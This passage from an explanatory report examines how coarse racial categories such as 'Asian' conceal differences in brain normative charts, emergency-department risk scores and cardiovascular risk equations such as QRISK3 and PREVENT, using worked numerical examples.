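| UK Biobank, White and Black | Deviation | 45% | 37% | 7% |
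| | Error | 87% | 73% | 51% |

Including race removed most of the differences in deviation scores in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, between White and Asian participants in UK Biobank, the share of regions with differences fell only from 25% to 19%.

The error results are harder to interpret. The deviation score is the error divided by a number that should be nearly the same for everyone in a region, so the two measures should give similar results. Instead, they give shares of 9% and 55% for the same people, which is hard to reconcile with the published formulas unless the bell-curve transformation had a very large effect. The rest of this section therefore relies on the deviation scores.

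The percentages count the regions that differed significantly and do not measure the size of the gaps. Larger samples make small gaps easier to detect, yet fewer regions differed significantly in UK Biobank, which has several times as many scanned Asian participants as the Connectome Project. The typical gap was therefore probably smaller in UK Biobank, relative to the normal variation between people.

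### What the mix of people can explain

A different mix of Asian participants could produce that result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese participants average 0.4 standard deviations below White participants in some brain region, while South Asian participants average the same as White participants. If all the Asian participants in the Connectome Project were East Asian and resembled the Chinese group, the gap would be 0.4. In UK Biobank, where about a quarter of the merged group is Chinese, it would be 0.1.

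The smaller gap would be harder to distinguish from chance, even with the larger sample. With 60 Asian and 700 White participants, a gap of 0.4 is 3.0 times its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). With 450 Asian and more than 30,000 White participants, a gap of 0.1 is 2.1 times its standard error.

There is some direct evidence that brains differ between Asian groups. *Population Differences in Brain Morphology and Microstructure* compared Chinese, Malay and Indian newborns, adjusting for age and body weight. It found differences in the shape of several structures deep in the brain, including the thalamus and the globus pallidus. But it did not compare cortical thickness in adults, so it can't show how large the differences would be in Rutherford and colleagues' data.

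Fewer regions also differed between Black and White participants in UK Biobank than in the Connectome Project, although the drop was smaller. This suggests that the mix of Asian participants is only part of the explanation. Black participants' backgrounds also differ between the two datasets, but a factor that affects everyone, such as age, could have lowered the counts for both groups.

### Why the sign reversed

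When race was left out, the model predicted a thicker motor cortex than UK Biobank's Asian participants had, so their average deviation there was negative. When race was included, the model predicted a thinner motor cortex than they had, and the average became positive. Rutherford and colleagues say the whole pattern seems to flip, but their text clearly supports a reversal only in the motor cortex. They suggest the flip may have happened because the training data included too few Asian participants or because a fixed adjustment for each race is too rigid.

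Mixing South Asian and Chinese participants would not normally reverse the group's average. When a model fits one adjustment to a group, it sets the adjustment close to the group's average difference, so the errors for its subgroups cancel. In the invented example, the adjustment would be −0.1. Chinese participants would then average −0.3 and South Asian participants +0.1:

- merged average = 0.25 × (−0.3) + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0

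The chart would fit neither subgroup, but the merged average would be zero, which would look like a perfect fit. The average would move away from zero if the test set had a different mix of subgroups from the training set, though probably not by much. For example, if 35% of the Asian test participants were Chinese instead of 25%, the average would be −0.04.

The same arithmetic weakens Rutherford and colleagues' second explanation. A rigid adjustment may be wrong for younger or older Asian participants, but the errors should still roughly cancel across the group.

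The mix of people labeled "Asian" could cause more trouble if one model covered both datasets, because a single Asian adjustment would apply to two different groups. The adjustment would be more accurate for UK Biobank's Asian participants, who were the larger group. But including race worked better for the Connectome Project's smaller group, so this is unlikely to be the main cause.

Chance error in the adjustment is a more plausible cause. An adjustment estimated from a limited number of people will be somewhat too high or too low, and this error shifts the score of every Asian person in the test set in the same direction. A standard significance test doesn't account for it. If the training and test sets contained equal numbers of Asian participants, the test would flag about 17% of the regions where there is no true difference, instead of the intended 5%, before any correction for multiple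 testing. People with a thicker cortex in one region also tend to have a thicker cortex in neighbouring regions, so the false differences could form large patches.

A small training group doesn't fully explain the result for UK Biobank's Asian participants, because including race worked well for two smaller groups. Honnorat and colleagues' UK Biobank scans included 448 participants in the four Asian groups but only 291 African and Caribbean participants, and the Connectome Project has even fewer Asian participants. The exception could be due to one unlucky division into training and test sets, which researchers could check by repeating the analysis with many random divisions.

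UK Biobank's Asian participants also appeared to have extreme scores (above 2 or below −2) more often than its Black and White participants in all three versions. Merging different groups widens the spread of scores, but a gap of 0.4 between Chinese and South Asian participants would raise the share of extreme scores only from about 4.6% to 4.9%, so the mix of groups is unlikely to be the main reason for this result either.

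### Age, scanners and families

Participants' average age was about 29 in the Connectome Project and 63 in UK Biobank. A gap between two populations can change between those ages, even if both datasets recruit from the same populations. *Population-specific brain charts reveal Chinese-Western differences in neurodevelopmental trajectories* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that average cortical thickness and several other brain measures peaked 0.9 to 1.7 years later in Chinese people than in Western ones. This is a reason not to assume that the gap is constant, though differences in timing during childhood don't establish what happens at 63.

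Age is also difficult to separate from the effects of the scanner when one dataset contains nearly all the young adults. In Honnorat and colleagues' pooled data from four studies, the average age of Connectome participants was more than three standard deviations from the overall average. Honnorat and colleagues used harmonisation, a statistical correction that aligns data from different scanners, partly because image processing also differed between the datasets.

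All the Connectome scans that Li and colleagues used came from one customised scanner at Washington University in St. Louis. Scanner differences can't explain a gap between White and Asian participants in that dataset, but they could help explain why its results differ from UK Biobank's. UK Biobank scans people at several centres. If most of its Asian participants attended one of them, a difference between centres could look like a difference between ethnic groups.

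The pre-trained charts adjust for scanning site. Users need calibration data from any new site to estimate this adjustment, according to the PCNtoolkit software guide *Using lifespan models to make predictions on new data*. The versions that Rutherford and colleagues trained themselves had no site term.

*Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (2025) tested software that outlines breast tumours in scans from several sources. The source of the scans was significantly related to accuracy in an analysis that also included ethnicity, and the pooled results were misleading about gaps in accuracy between ethnic groups.

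The Connectome Project's recruitment of twins and siblings matters too. Relatives tend to have similar brains, so three siblings provide less information about a population than three unrelated people. A common formula for the effective sample size is:

- effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of participants, *m* is the number from each family and *r* is the correlation between relatives on the measurement. With 60 people in families of three and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is 60 ÷ 2, or 30.

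Rutherford and colleagues do not mention family structure. A test that treats relatives as unrelated makes differences look more certain than they are. In the invented example above, the Connectome gap was 3.0 times its standard error. Halving both groups' effective sample sizes would reduce it to 2.1 times, the same as in UK Biobank. Family recruitment could therefore explain some of the extra significant regions in the Connectome Project, for Black participants as well as Asian ones.

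Relatives can also make a model look more accurate. If one sibling is in the training set and another in the test set, the model is tested on someone similar to a person it has already learned from. With so few Asian families in the Connectome Project, this could help explain why the race adjustment seemed to work better there.

Researchers could use UK Biobank's detailed labels to test more directly whether the mix of people labeled "Asian" matters, by calculating separate deviation scores for its Chinese and Indian participants. If the mix matters and the Connectome Project's Asian participants are mostly East Asian, their scores should be closer to those of the Chinese participants than to those of the Indian participants. Age and scanners would still differ between the datasets, but they would differ much less between the two UK Biobank groups.

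### Predicting race from the scores

Rutherford and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict each person's self-reported race from their 148 deviation scores. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each group from the other two.

| Dataset | Group | Pre-trained | Race left out | Race included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome Project | Asian | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| | Black | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
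| | White | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| UK Biobank | Asian | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| | Black | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| | White | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

All the AUROC values are well above 0.5, but a classifier can have a high AUROC and still mislabel most people in some groups. With the pre-trained scores in UK Biobank, the classifier correctly identified 99% of White participants but only 9% of Asian and 7% of Black participants. Nearly everyone in that sample was White, so a classifier could be right most of the time by labelling almost everyone White.

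Including race had its most surprising effect on Asian participants in the Connectome Project. It cut the share of regions with a significant difference from 49% to 9%, but made these participants easier to identify. Chance error in the race adjustment could explain this. If the training set had 25 Asian participants, the error would typically be 1 ÷ √25, or 0.2 standard deviations, in each region. An error of this size is hard to detect in a single region, but every Asian participant's 148 scores would contain the same pattern of errors. Under idealised assumptions, the best possible classifier could reach an AUROC of about 0.96 from this pattern alone.

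The adjustment may therefore have added information about the label that was not in the brain scans. Siblings could also have raised the AUROC if the researchers trained the classifier on some members of a family and tested it on others. Rutherford and colleagues warn against interpreting the group differences as biological, since race may stand in for unmeasured influences such as racism.

### African American and white participants

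Li and colleagues studied a different kind of model in the Connectome Project, one that predicts people's scores on psychological and physical tests from resting-state functional connectivity. This measures how much activity in different brain regions rises and falls together while a person lies in the scanner without a task. To deal with the family problem, they kept members of each family together when they divided the data, and they repeated the division at least 40 times.

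They matched African American participants with white participants who had similar test scores, ages and head movement, among other things. Their main measure of accuracy was:

- accuracy = 1 − (average squared error in the group ÷ variance of the scores in the training data)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the errors are as large as the normal variation in scores. Six of the 51 test scores that could be analysed were reasonably predictable, and for five of these the predictions were significantly more accurate for white participants.

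Li and colleagues found a less consistent gap in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, which scans American children. Of nine predictable scores, four favoured white children, one favoured African American children and the other four showed no significant difference. They then trained new models on each group separately, using the same number of children each time:

| Training group | More accurate for white children | More accurate for African American children | No significant difference |
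|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 26 scores | 2 | 8 |
| Half of each | 24 | 5 | 7 |
| African American only | 19 | 8 | 9 |

Training on African American children narrowed the gap but did not close it. Li and colleagues suggest that other steps could contribute to the gap, such as aligning every scan to a template built mostly from white people's brains, or using psychological tests that are less valid for minority groups.

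The choice of accuracy measure also changed some results. For 13 scores in the Connectome Project, the correlation between predicted and actual scores led to a different conclusion than the main accuracy measure did. Correlation is unaffected by an error that shifts every prediction by the same amount, and for six of those scores the shift was larger for African American participants.

In both datasets, Li and colleagues kept Asian participants in the training data for the main models but reported no results for them, comparing only African American and white participants. They note that researchers often group Chinese and Indian people together as "Asian" despite large differences in culture and diet. Even if the labels had allowed it, dividing the category further would have been difficult with 59 Asian or Pacific Islander participants in one dataset and 110 Asian participants in the other.

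### One chart or several

Two recent studies disagree about whether different populations need their own brain charts. Sun and colleagues built charts from 43,037 people in China and compared them with charts from 56,339 people in Europe, North America and Oceania, excluding people of Asian ancestry. They tested both sets of charts on 1,368 healthy Chinese people whose data were not used to build either set. The Chinese charts were more accurate overall, and at least 10% more accurate for 41 of 296 brain measurements.

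The improvement was greatest for cortical thickness in and around the motor cortex, where it exceeded 20%. Rutherford and colleagues' model overestimated thickness in the same area for Asian participants in UK Biobank. The two findings may be related, but probably only about a quarter of those participants were Chinese.

Ge, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical validation of race-neutral normative brain morphometry models across ethnoracially diverse populations*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about shared charts. They tested CentileBrain, a set of charts that uses no information about race, on 4,862 healthy people from several continents. The developers had trained it on 37,407 people, most of them white but some from East Asia. For cortical thickness, the average error was below 5% of the measured value in every group. Across all brain measurements, errors did not differ significantly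 from those in the training sample in 93.4% of 10,800 comparisons.

Small average errors do not rule out the kind of gap that Rutherford and colleagues measured. If a group's thickness is 0.3 standard deviations below the prediction on average, the mean absolute error rises by only about 4%, because individuals differ much more than groups do. The same shift almost doubles the share of people with deviation scores below −2. Ge and colleagues did find average deviation scores close to zero, but illustrated this with only three brain measurements.

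They harmonised the data across sites before applying the charts, which could also have hidden some differences. If a site scanned only Chinese people, aligning its data with the others could remove a real population difference along with the effect of the scanner. This is less of a concern for the groups they defined by genetic ancestry, because all of those participants came from the American study of children that Li and colleagues also used. Those groups were African, Admixed American, East Asian and European, so the test included no South Asian group.

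Ge and colleagues also compared CentileBrain with the Chinese charts on 123 Chinese participants in UK Biobank, aged 47 to 76. The two had similar errors, and CentileBrain explained more of the variation between people. Ge and colleagues point out that CentileBrain, unlike the Western charts in Sun and colleagues' comparison, was trained on data that included Asian participants, and that it used a different statistical method.

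The two tests also differed in where participants were scanned. Sun and colleagues tested people from hospitals that had contributed training data to both models, although the Western model's training data included only 1,223 people from those hospitals. Ge and colleagues applied the Chinese charts, without retraining them, to people scanned in Britain. Charts built in China might work better for patients in Beijing than for Chinese participants in UK Biobank, because of differences in scanners and living conditions as well as ancestry.

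Sun and colleagues argue for Chinese charts partly by citing differences in deviation scores between white, Asian and Black participants in UK Biobank. If the Asian group was a merged one like Rutherford and colleagues', most of its members were South Asian, so the differences are weak evidence about how well Western charts fit Chinese people.

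## How much variation broad groups hide in clinical risk scores

The heart-scan study tested its software on only 27 Chinese participants, so it could not show how often broad groups hide large differences. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) used far more data, from about 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department. The risk scores' performance often varied more among the detailed groups inside a broad category than among the broad categories. Two later studies of heart-disease prediction in California found the same for one measure but not for others.

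### A test with 26 detailed groups

The records cover 201,000 adults who visited Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. At registration, patients could give a broad label, such as "Asian", or a more specific one, such as "Asian - Chinese". Movva and colleagues counted people who gave only a broad label as a separate detailed group, for a total of 26 groups in four categories.

| Broad group | Visits | Named detailed groups | Visits with only a broad label |
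|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 18,321 | Chinese (7,271), Indian (1,549), Southeast Asian (1,512), Korean (774) | 39% |
| Black | 92,168 | Cape Verdean (7,588), African (4,837), Caribbean (3,625) | 83% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 35,205 | Puerto Rican (13,913), Dominican (8,260) and eight others | 9% |
| White | 244,093 | Russian (6,018), Brazilian (1,466), Portuguese (1,427), Eastern European (1,297), other European (8,916) | 92% |

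They studied three outcomes:

- admission to hospital, which followed about 45% of visits
- a critical outcome, meaning death in hospital or a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (about 6%)
- a return to the emergency department within 72 hours of leaving it (about 3%)

Two of the five risk scores, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage (CART), are simple existing formulas that use age and vital signs such as heart rate. For the other three, Movva and colleagues trained one model per outcome on 64 variables. These included age, vital signs, earlier visits and existing illnesses, but not race.

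The four measures were the false positive rate, the false negative rate, AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall. A score no better than chance has an AUPRC equal to the base rate, which is about 0.45 for admission and 0.03 for return visits. A group with a low base rate therefore tends to have a low AUPRC even if the model ranks that group's patients well.

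Movva and colleagues trained each model on 30% of the patients and tested it on the other 70%, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. The large test sets gave more precise results for small groups. They then checked whether any detailed group differed significantly from its broad group as a whole, after correcting for 312 comparisons.

At least one subgroup differed in 34 of the 48 combinations of outcome, measure and broad group. These included all 12 combinations for the false positive rate, 8 each for AUPRC and the false negative rate, and 6 for AUROC. The models had a lower AUPRC for Brazilian patients than for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes. Korean and Southeast Asian patients were often the outliers in the Asian category.

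### Variation within and between broad groups

A significant difference can still be small. To compare sizes, Movva and colleagues calculated two figures for each outcome and measure:

- between-group variation = standard deviation of the results for the four broad groups
- within-group variation = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄) ÷ 4

Here *s*₁ is the standard deviation across the detailed groups in the first broad group, *s*₂ the same for the second, and so on. Suppose false negative rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across four broad groups, and standard deviations of 2, 4, 5 and 7 points across the detailed groups within them. The within-group variation averages 4.5 points, so comparing only the broad groups leaves out the larger part of the differences.

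For the trained models, the within-group figure was larger in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and more than twice as large in some.

Small groups produce noisier results, which could inflate the within-group figure. To check this, Movva and colleagues cut the broad groups to about 15% of their size to match the detailed groups' average number of patients. The within-group figure was still larger in the same nine comparisons. But this matches only the average size, and the smallest groups contribute most of the noise. Based on visit counts, chance would still add nearly three times as much variance to the within-group figure as to the between-group figure, if every visit were equally informative. The evidence that the within-group figure is larger is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much larger it is.

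The calculation also gives every detailed group equal weight. Suppose the model's miss rate were 10 percentage points higher for Brazilian patients than for each of the other five White groups. The standard deviation across the six groups would be 3.7 points. Weighting each group by its number of visits would reduce the standard deviation to 0.8 points, because Brazilian patients made only 0.6% of White patients' visits. Equal weights are useful for finding badly served groups, but they exaggerate how much a detailed label would reveal about a typical White patient.

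### What explained the differences

A lack of training data was not the main cause of the variation. None of the four measures correlated significantly with group size for admission or critical outcomes, although AUPRC and the false positive rate did for return visits.

NEWS provides another check because it was not trained on these patients. The 26 groups had nearly the same order by AUPRC under NEWS as under the trained models, with correlations of 0.93 for admission and 0.89 for critical outcomes. Part of that agreement is automatic, since AUPRC rises with the base rate for any score.

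Base rates mattered more. They had correlations of 0.56 to 0.88 in strength with AUPRC and the two error rates. Brazilian patients went on to a hospital bed less often than White patients as a whole, and the model missed more of those who did while wrongly flagging fewer of those who didn't. Movva and colleagues say that it underpredicted their risk. A lower base rate can produce the same pattern without any underprediction, as an invented example shows. The model's predictions are exactly right for both groups, and it flags anyone whose risk is at least 50%:

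| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 60% risk | 500 | 200 |
| Patients with a 20% risk | 500 | 800 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

Group B has fewer high-risk members, so a larger share of its cases comes from people below the cut-off. A hospital that relied on the flag would miss more than half of group B's cases. Recalibrating the model would not help, because its predictions are already correct.

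Some detailed groups were miscalibrated as well. Movva and colleagues sorted patients into ten bands of predicted risk and averaged the absolute difference between predicted and observed rates. Across all patients, the error was 2.5 percentage points for admission and below 0.3 points for the other two outcomes. But in 8 of the 12 combinations of outcome and broad group, at least one detailed group had a significantly different error from the broad group as a whole.

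The differences in AUROC did not correlate with base rates, so base rates cannot explain them. Patients' characteristics are another possible cause. Indian patients had a diagnosis of hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid, 2.9 times as often as other Asian patients. By the same comparison, Chinese patients had chronic hepatitis B 2.5 times as often, and Korean patients had a diagnosis of alcohol abuse 3.5 times as often. A model can rank patients well in one group and badly in another if some illnesses are easier to assess from its input data.

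The last possibility is that the same characteristic implies a different risk in different groups. Movva and colleagues compared two models within each broad category. The first gave each detailed group its own constant but gave each characteristic the same weight in every group. The second also let the weights differ by group. The second model fitted significantly better for admission and critical outcomes in all four categories, but not for return visits among Asian patients.

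One characteristic whose weight varied was the urgency score, from 1 to 5, that nurses assign to patients on arrival. For critical outcomes, its weight differed between detailed groups within the Asian, Black and White categories, so nurses may have judged urgency more accurately for some groups than others. For admission, its weight did not differ significantly in any category.

These tests are the weakest part of the analysis. At the average rate, the 774 visits by Korean patients would include only about 46 critical outcomes, too few to estimate dozens of separate weights. With so little data per weight, the test can detect differences too easily, so its very small *p*-values don't reliably show how strong the evidence is.

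### Patients with only a broad label, and other limits

The 39% of Asian visits with only a broad label came from 45% of the Asian patients. Some of these patients may not have identified with a narrower group, and others may not have found theirs on the form or known that they could name one. Movva and colleagues found no clear link between whether patients gave a detailed label and their insurance, year of visit or how they arrived.

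Patients with and without a detailed label differed medically. Asian patients without one had a diagnosis of alcohol intoxication 2.3 times as often as other Asian patients. Black patients without one had more long-term illnesses than those who named a specific group, perhaps because immigrants, who are often healthier, were more likely to name one. The result for "Indian" patients therefore may not apply to Indian patients who registered only as Asian.

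Movva and colleagues followed US census guidance and counted Brazilian patients as White, a choice that some researchers dispute. Moving them to Hispanic or Latino would hardly change the White average, but they would make up 4% of Hispanic or Latino visits. The label "Southeast Asian" is itself broad and could cover Vietnamese, Thai and Cambodian patients.

All of the data came from one Boston hospital, so the patterns may not hold elsewhere. Admission also depends partly on staff decisions, so a difference between groups could reflect how doctors treat them as well as how ill they are. The same question can be tested in heart disease, where outcomes are clearer and the Asian groups are larger.

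### Diabetes and heart disease within the Asian category

*PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 542,848 members of the Kaiser Permanente health system in Southern California, who were followed for up to ten years. None had a history of heart failure or of disease caused by narrowed arteries. The disease rates in the table are new cases per 1,000 people per year, adjusted for age and sex. An ischaemic stroke is caused by a blocked blood vessel.

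| Group | Adults | Diabetes at start | Heart attack | Ischaemic stroke | All cardiovascular disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 13,874 | 8.8% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 2.60 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 17.3% | 1.32 | 0.80 | 4.09 |
| Japanese | 5,226 | 15.2% | 0.95 | 0.64 | 3.06 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 11.5% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 2.55 |
| South Asian | 9,793 | 15.3% | 1.35 | 0.55 | 3.47 |
| Vietnamese | 8,524 | 8.4% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 2.79 |
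| Other Southeast Asian | 5,197 | 11.0% | 1.01 | 0.83 | 3.44 |
| All Asian | 110,855 | 13.0% | 1.15 | 0.76 | 3.73 |
| Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 16.7% | 1.97 | 1.12 | 5.97 |
| White | 424,277 | 9.1% | 1.53 | 0.91 | 5.22 |

Asian adults in this sample had diabetes more often than White adults overall, but two of the seven named groups, Chinese and Vietnamese adults, had it slightly less often. Diabetes was about twice as common among Filipino adults as in either of those two groups.

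The order of the groups also depends on the disease. South Asian adults had heart attacks at 2.3 times the rate of Chinese adults but had the lowest rate of ischaemic stroke. A heart attack model and a stroke model could therefore err in opposite directions for the same two groups.

Among the Asian adults, 24.3% did not name a detailed group. Subtracting the named groups from the total shows that 10.4% of those who named no group had diabetes, compared with 13.8% of those who did. As in Boston, the people with missing detail were not a random sample.

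Even a narrower label such as South Asian can go with different risks in different countries. In a British study of a million patients, *Ethnicity and the first diagnosis of a wide range of cardiovascular diseases*, South Asian patients had more coronary disease than White patients and a 29% higher rate of ischaemic stroke. In California, South Asian adults had about 40% fewer ischaemic strokes than White adults and did not have more heart attacks. The British group probably included larger shares of Pakistani and Bangladeshi people. The Californians all had health insurance, and Indian Americans have high incomes on average.

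### QRISK3, which uses detailed groups

British doctors estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease with a family of scores called QRISK. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, built the third version from the records of 7.89 million people in England. The score takes ethnic group as an input, with nine options:

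- White or not recorded
- Indian
- Pakistani
- Bangladeshi
- other Asian
- Chinese
- Black Caribbean
- Black African
- other

Each group has its own adjustment, which works by multiplying the person's hazard, the rate at which new disease occurs:

- ten-year risk = 1 − *S*^*h*

Here *S* is the chance that an otherwise identical White person stays free of the disease for ten years, and *h* is the multiplier for the person's group. If *S* is 0.92, the White person's risk is 8%. With an invented multiplier of 1.3, the other person's risk is 1 − 0.92^1.3, or 10.3%. British guidance at the time classed a risk of 10% or more as high, so the group label alone would move this person into the high-risk category.

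The previous version, QRISK2, raises the score for some groups in the current census's Asian category and lowers it for others. *Survival Benefits of Statins for Primary Prevention* scored everyone as White because its records lacked ethnicity. It noted that this would make the score too low for Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi people and too high for Chinese men. A single Asian adjustment would have to average these increases and decreases.

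Detailed ethnicity categories help only if people's ethnicity is recorded. About 38% of the people in the data Hippisley-Cox and colleagues used had no recorded ethnicity. The researchers counted them as White, and they made up 42% of that category. The White baseline therefore includes an unknown number of people from minority groups, which could make the adjustments for other groups somewhat too small.

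Parsons, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested QRISK3 on 403,370 UK Biobank participants in *Independent external validation of the QRISK3 cardiovascular disease risk prediction model*. They measured how well it ranked people by risk using Harrell's C statistic, a version of AUROC for follow-up studies. C is the share of comparable pairs in which the person who became ill first had the higher predicted risk. It was 0.722 for women and 0.697 for men, well below the 0.88 and 0.86 that Hippisley-Cox and colleagues reported in English general practices.

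QRISK3 overpredicted risk in UK Biobank by as much as 20%, probably in part because the volunteers are healthier than the general population. Their narrower age range also makes it harder to rank them by risk, because age strongly predicts heart disease. A low C statistic in one group can therefore reflect who is in the group rather than a fault in the score.

Parsons and colleagues reported these results by sex and age. Results by detailed ethnic group would be much less certain. At the average rate, the 140 Bangladeshi participants in their sample would have had about eight cases of cardiovascular disease, compared with about 70 among Pakistani participants, 75 among Chinese participants and 230 among Indian participants.

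The eligibility rules also changed the mix of groups. Parsons and colleagues excluded people who already had cardiovascular disease or took cholesterol-lowering drugs, as the developers of QRISK3 had done. Based on Fry and colleagues' counts of the full cohort, this removed about 30% of Indian participants and 41% of Bangladeshi participants, but only 13% of Chinese participants. A team that merged these groups after the exclusions would get an "Asian" category with a larger Chinese share and fewer people with known health problems than in the full cohort, even though the labels were the same.

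British validations have often used broader ethnic groups than the risk score does. For example, *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease* (Tillin, Hughes and colleagues, 2013) tested QRISK2 on White European, South Asian and African Caribbean people in west London, with 1,377 people in the South Asian group. A comparison that uses a single South Asian group can't show whether QRISK2's separate adjustments for Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi people are right.

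### PREVENT, which leaves race out

The American Heart Association took the opposite approach in 2023 with its PREVENT equations, which leave out race. They use age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and a few other factors. A fuller version can add long-term blood sugar, a urine test for kidney damage and neighbourhood deprivation. American guidelines adopted PREVENT in 2026, according to the review *Are Current Lipid Guidelines Adequate for South Asian Patients?*, although Asian and Pacific Islander people made up less than 3% of the sample used to develop the equations.

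According to the review, no dedicated validation in South Asians exists yet. Two larger studies do report results for them, one by Au and colleagues and one by Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025). The second, *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, followed 361,778 patients of Sutter Health, a Northern Californian health system, for an average of 8.1 years. The table shows results for all cardiovascular disease with the basic equation.

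| Group | C statistic (Au and colleagues) | Predicted ÷ observed risk (Au and colleagues) | C statistic (Yan and colleagues) | Calibration slope (Yan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.764 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| All Asian | 0.773 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Chinese | 0.806 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Filipino | 0.760 | 1.06 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Japanese | 0.757 | 1.23 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Korean | 0.748 | 1.39 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
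| South Asian or Indian | 0.761 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Vietnamese | 0.738 | 1.23 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

A calibration ratio above 1 means that PREVENT predicted too much disease, whereas Yan and colleagues read a calibration slope below 1 as overprediction. They calculated the slope by sorting patients into ten bands of predicted risk and measuring how steeply observed risk rose with predicted risk.

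A slope of 1 doesn't guarantee correct predictions. If the predicted risks in three bands are 2%, 4% and 6% and the observed risks are 1%, 3% and 5%, the slope is exactly 1 but every prediction is too high. Indian patients had an almost perfect slope of 0.99, but predicted risk was at least 1.23 times observed risk in every Asian group in the same study, including Indian patients.

Those ratios are probably too high. The observed risks match the simple proportion of patients who became ill during follow-up, which averaged about eight years, while PREVENT predicts risk over ten years. A rough correction lowers the ratio for Chinese patients from 1.54 to about 1.3, close to the 1.29 that Au and colleagues found using a method that allowed for people who left the study early.

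The studies found that PREVENT overpredicts risk for Chinese adults and underpredicts it for White adults. Their results differ for Filipino adults, whose predicted risk was nearly right in Southern California but clearly too high in Northern California. The studies did not measure identical outcomes, since Yan and colleagues counted diagnoses from clinics as well as hospitals, whereas Au and colleagues relied on hospital and death records.

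The C statistics for particular groups did not replicate across the two studies. Vietnamese adults had the lowest C statistic in one study and matched the Asian average in the other. In Au and colleagues' study, the C statistics for every Asian group except the Chinese group were between 0.738 and 0.761, with overlapping confidence intervals. Differences of this size also occur between places. In *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, QRISK3's C statistic for women was 0.862 in England and 0.831 in the rest of the UK.

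The known risk factors in PREVENT do not explain all of the calibration differences. Yan and colleagues compared Filipino and Mexican patients, who had similar ages, blood pressure and rates of diabetes. PREVENT overpredicted risk for Filipino patients but was accurate for Mexican patients.

In Au and colleagues' data, the fuller version of PREVENT, which adds blood and urine tests, lowered the Asian ratio from 1.18 to 0.96 and narrowed the range among Asian groups from 1.04–1.39 to 0.83–1.07. But it made predictions worse for White adults, whose ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Au and colleagues suggest that Asian adults may have lacked the extra tests more often, but in their table, blood sugar results were missing for 70% of Asian adults and 77% of White adults.

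Au and colleagues also kept Pacific Islanders separate from Asians, unlike the Human Connectome Project. PREVENT underestimated risk for Pacific Islanders, with a ratio of 0.86. Merging the two groups would have produced a ratio of about 1.15, and PREVENT would have appeared to overestimate Pacific Islanders' risk.

### Little hidden variation among Hispanic patients

Yan and colleagues' results for Hispanic patients are the best counterexample to the Boston findings. The C statistics were 0.80 for Mexican patients, 0.82 for Puerto Rican patients and 0.80 for other Hispanic patients. The calibration slopes were 1.01, 0.95 and 1.04, respectively. On this evidence, the overall Hispanic C statistic of 0.80 and calibration slope of 1.02 describe all three subgroups well.

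Yan and colleagues point out that risk factors such as smoking and diabetes varied less among their Hispanic groups than among their Asian ones, which may explain the difference. But the test was also less detailed for Hispanic patients. Half of them were in the "other" group, which combined Cubans, Costa Ricans and others. Only 861 were Puerto Rican, and the confidence interval for their calibration slope, 0.54 to 1.36, does not rule out a large error. In Boston, Movva and colleagues could separate ten named Hispanic groups, and they found significant differences in 9 of 12 combinations of outcome and measure.

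### What a group adjustment can repair

A score that overpredicts for one group is fairly easy to correct. In Au and colleagues' data, dividing each Chinese adult's predicted risk by 1.29 would make the average prediction match the observed rate. A prediction of 12.9%, for example, would become 10%.

The correction would not change AUROC or the C statistic among Chinese adults, because it would keep their scores in the same order. QRISK3's multipliers also preserve the order of scores within each group. A similar correction for Vietnamese adults could fix their ratio of 1.23, but their C statistic would stay at 0.738. Movva and colleagues make the same point about their own models and add that AUPRC would not change either.

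To rank people better within a group, a model needs more informative inputs or weights that differ by group. Refitting the whole model with group labels could change that ranking slightly, because the weights of age and the other inputs might shift.

Adjusting scores by group can change the AUROC of a merged category. In the earlier example with four patients, the merged AUROC was 0.75 because the Chinese patient with diabetes (0.3) ranked below the Indian patient without it (0.8). Adding 0.55 to both Chinese scores would reverse that order and raise the merged AUROC to 1, while each group's own AUROC would stay at 1.

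The adjustment also has to use the right groups. If doctors divided every Asian adult's prediction by 1.18, the ratio for the whole category, the average prediction for Asian adults would be correct, but the ratios for the detailed groups would range from 0.88 to 1.18. Predictions would go from 8% too high to 8% too low for South Asian adults, and from 6% too high to 10% too low for Filipino adults. These two groups had the highest rates of heart attack in the Asian category, so the broad correction could delay treatment for people who need it.

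### The Boston calculation applied to heart disease

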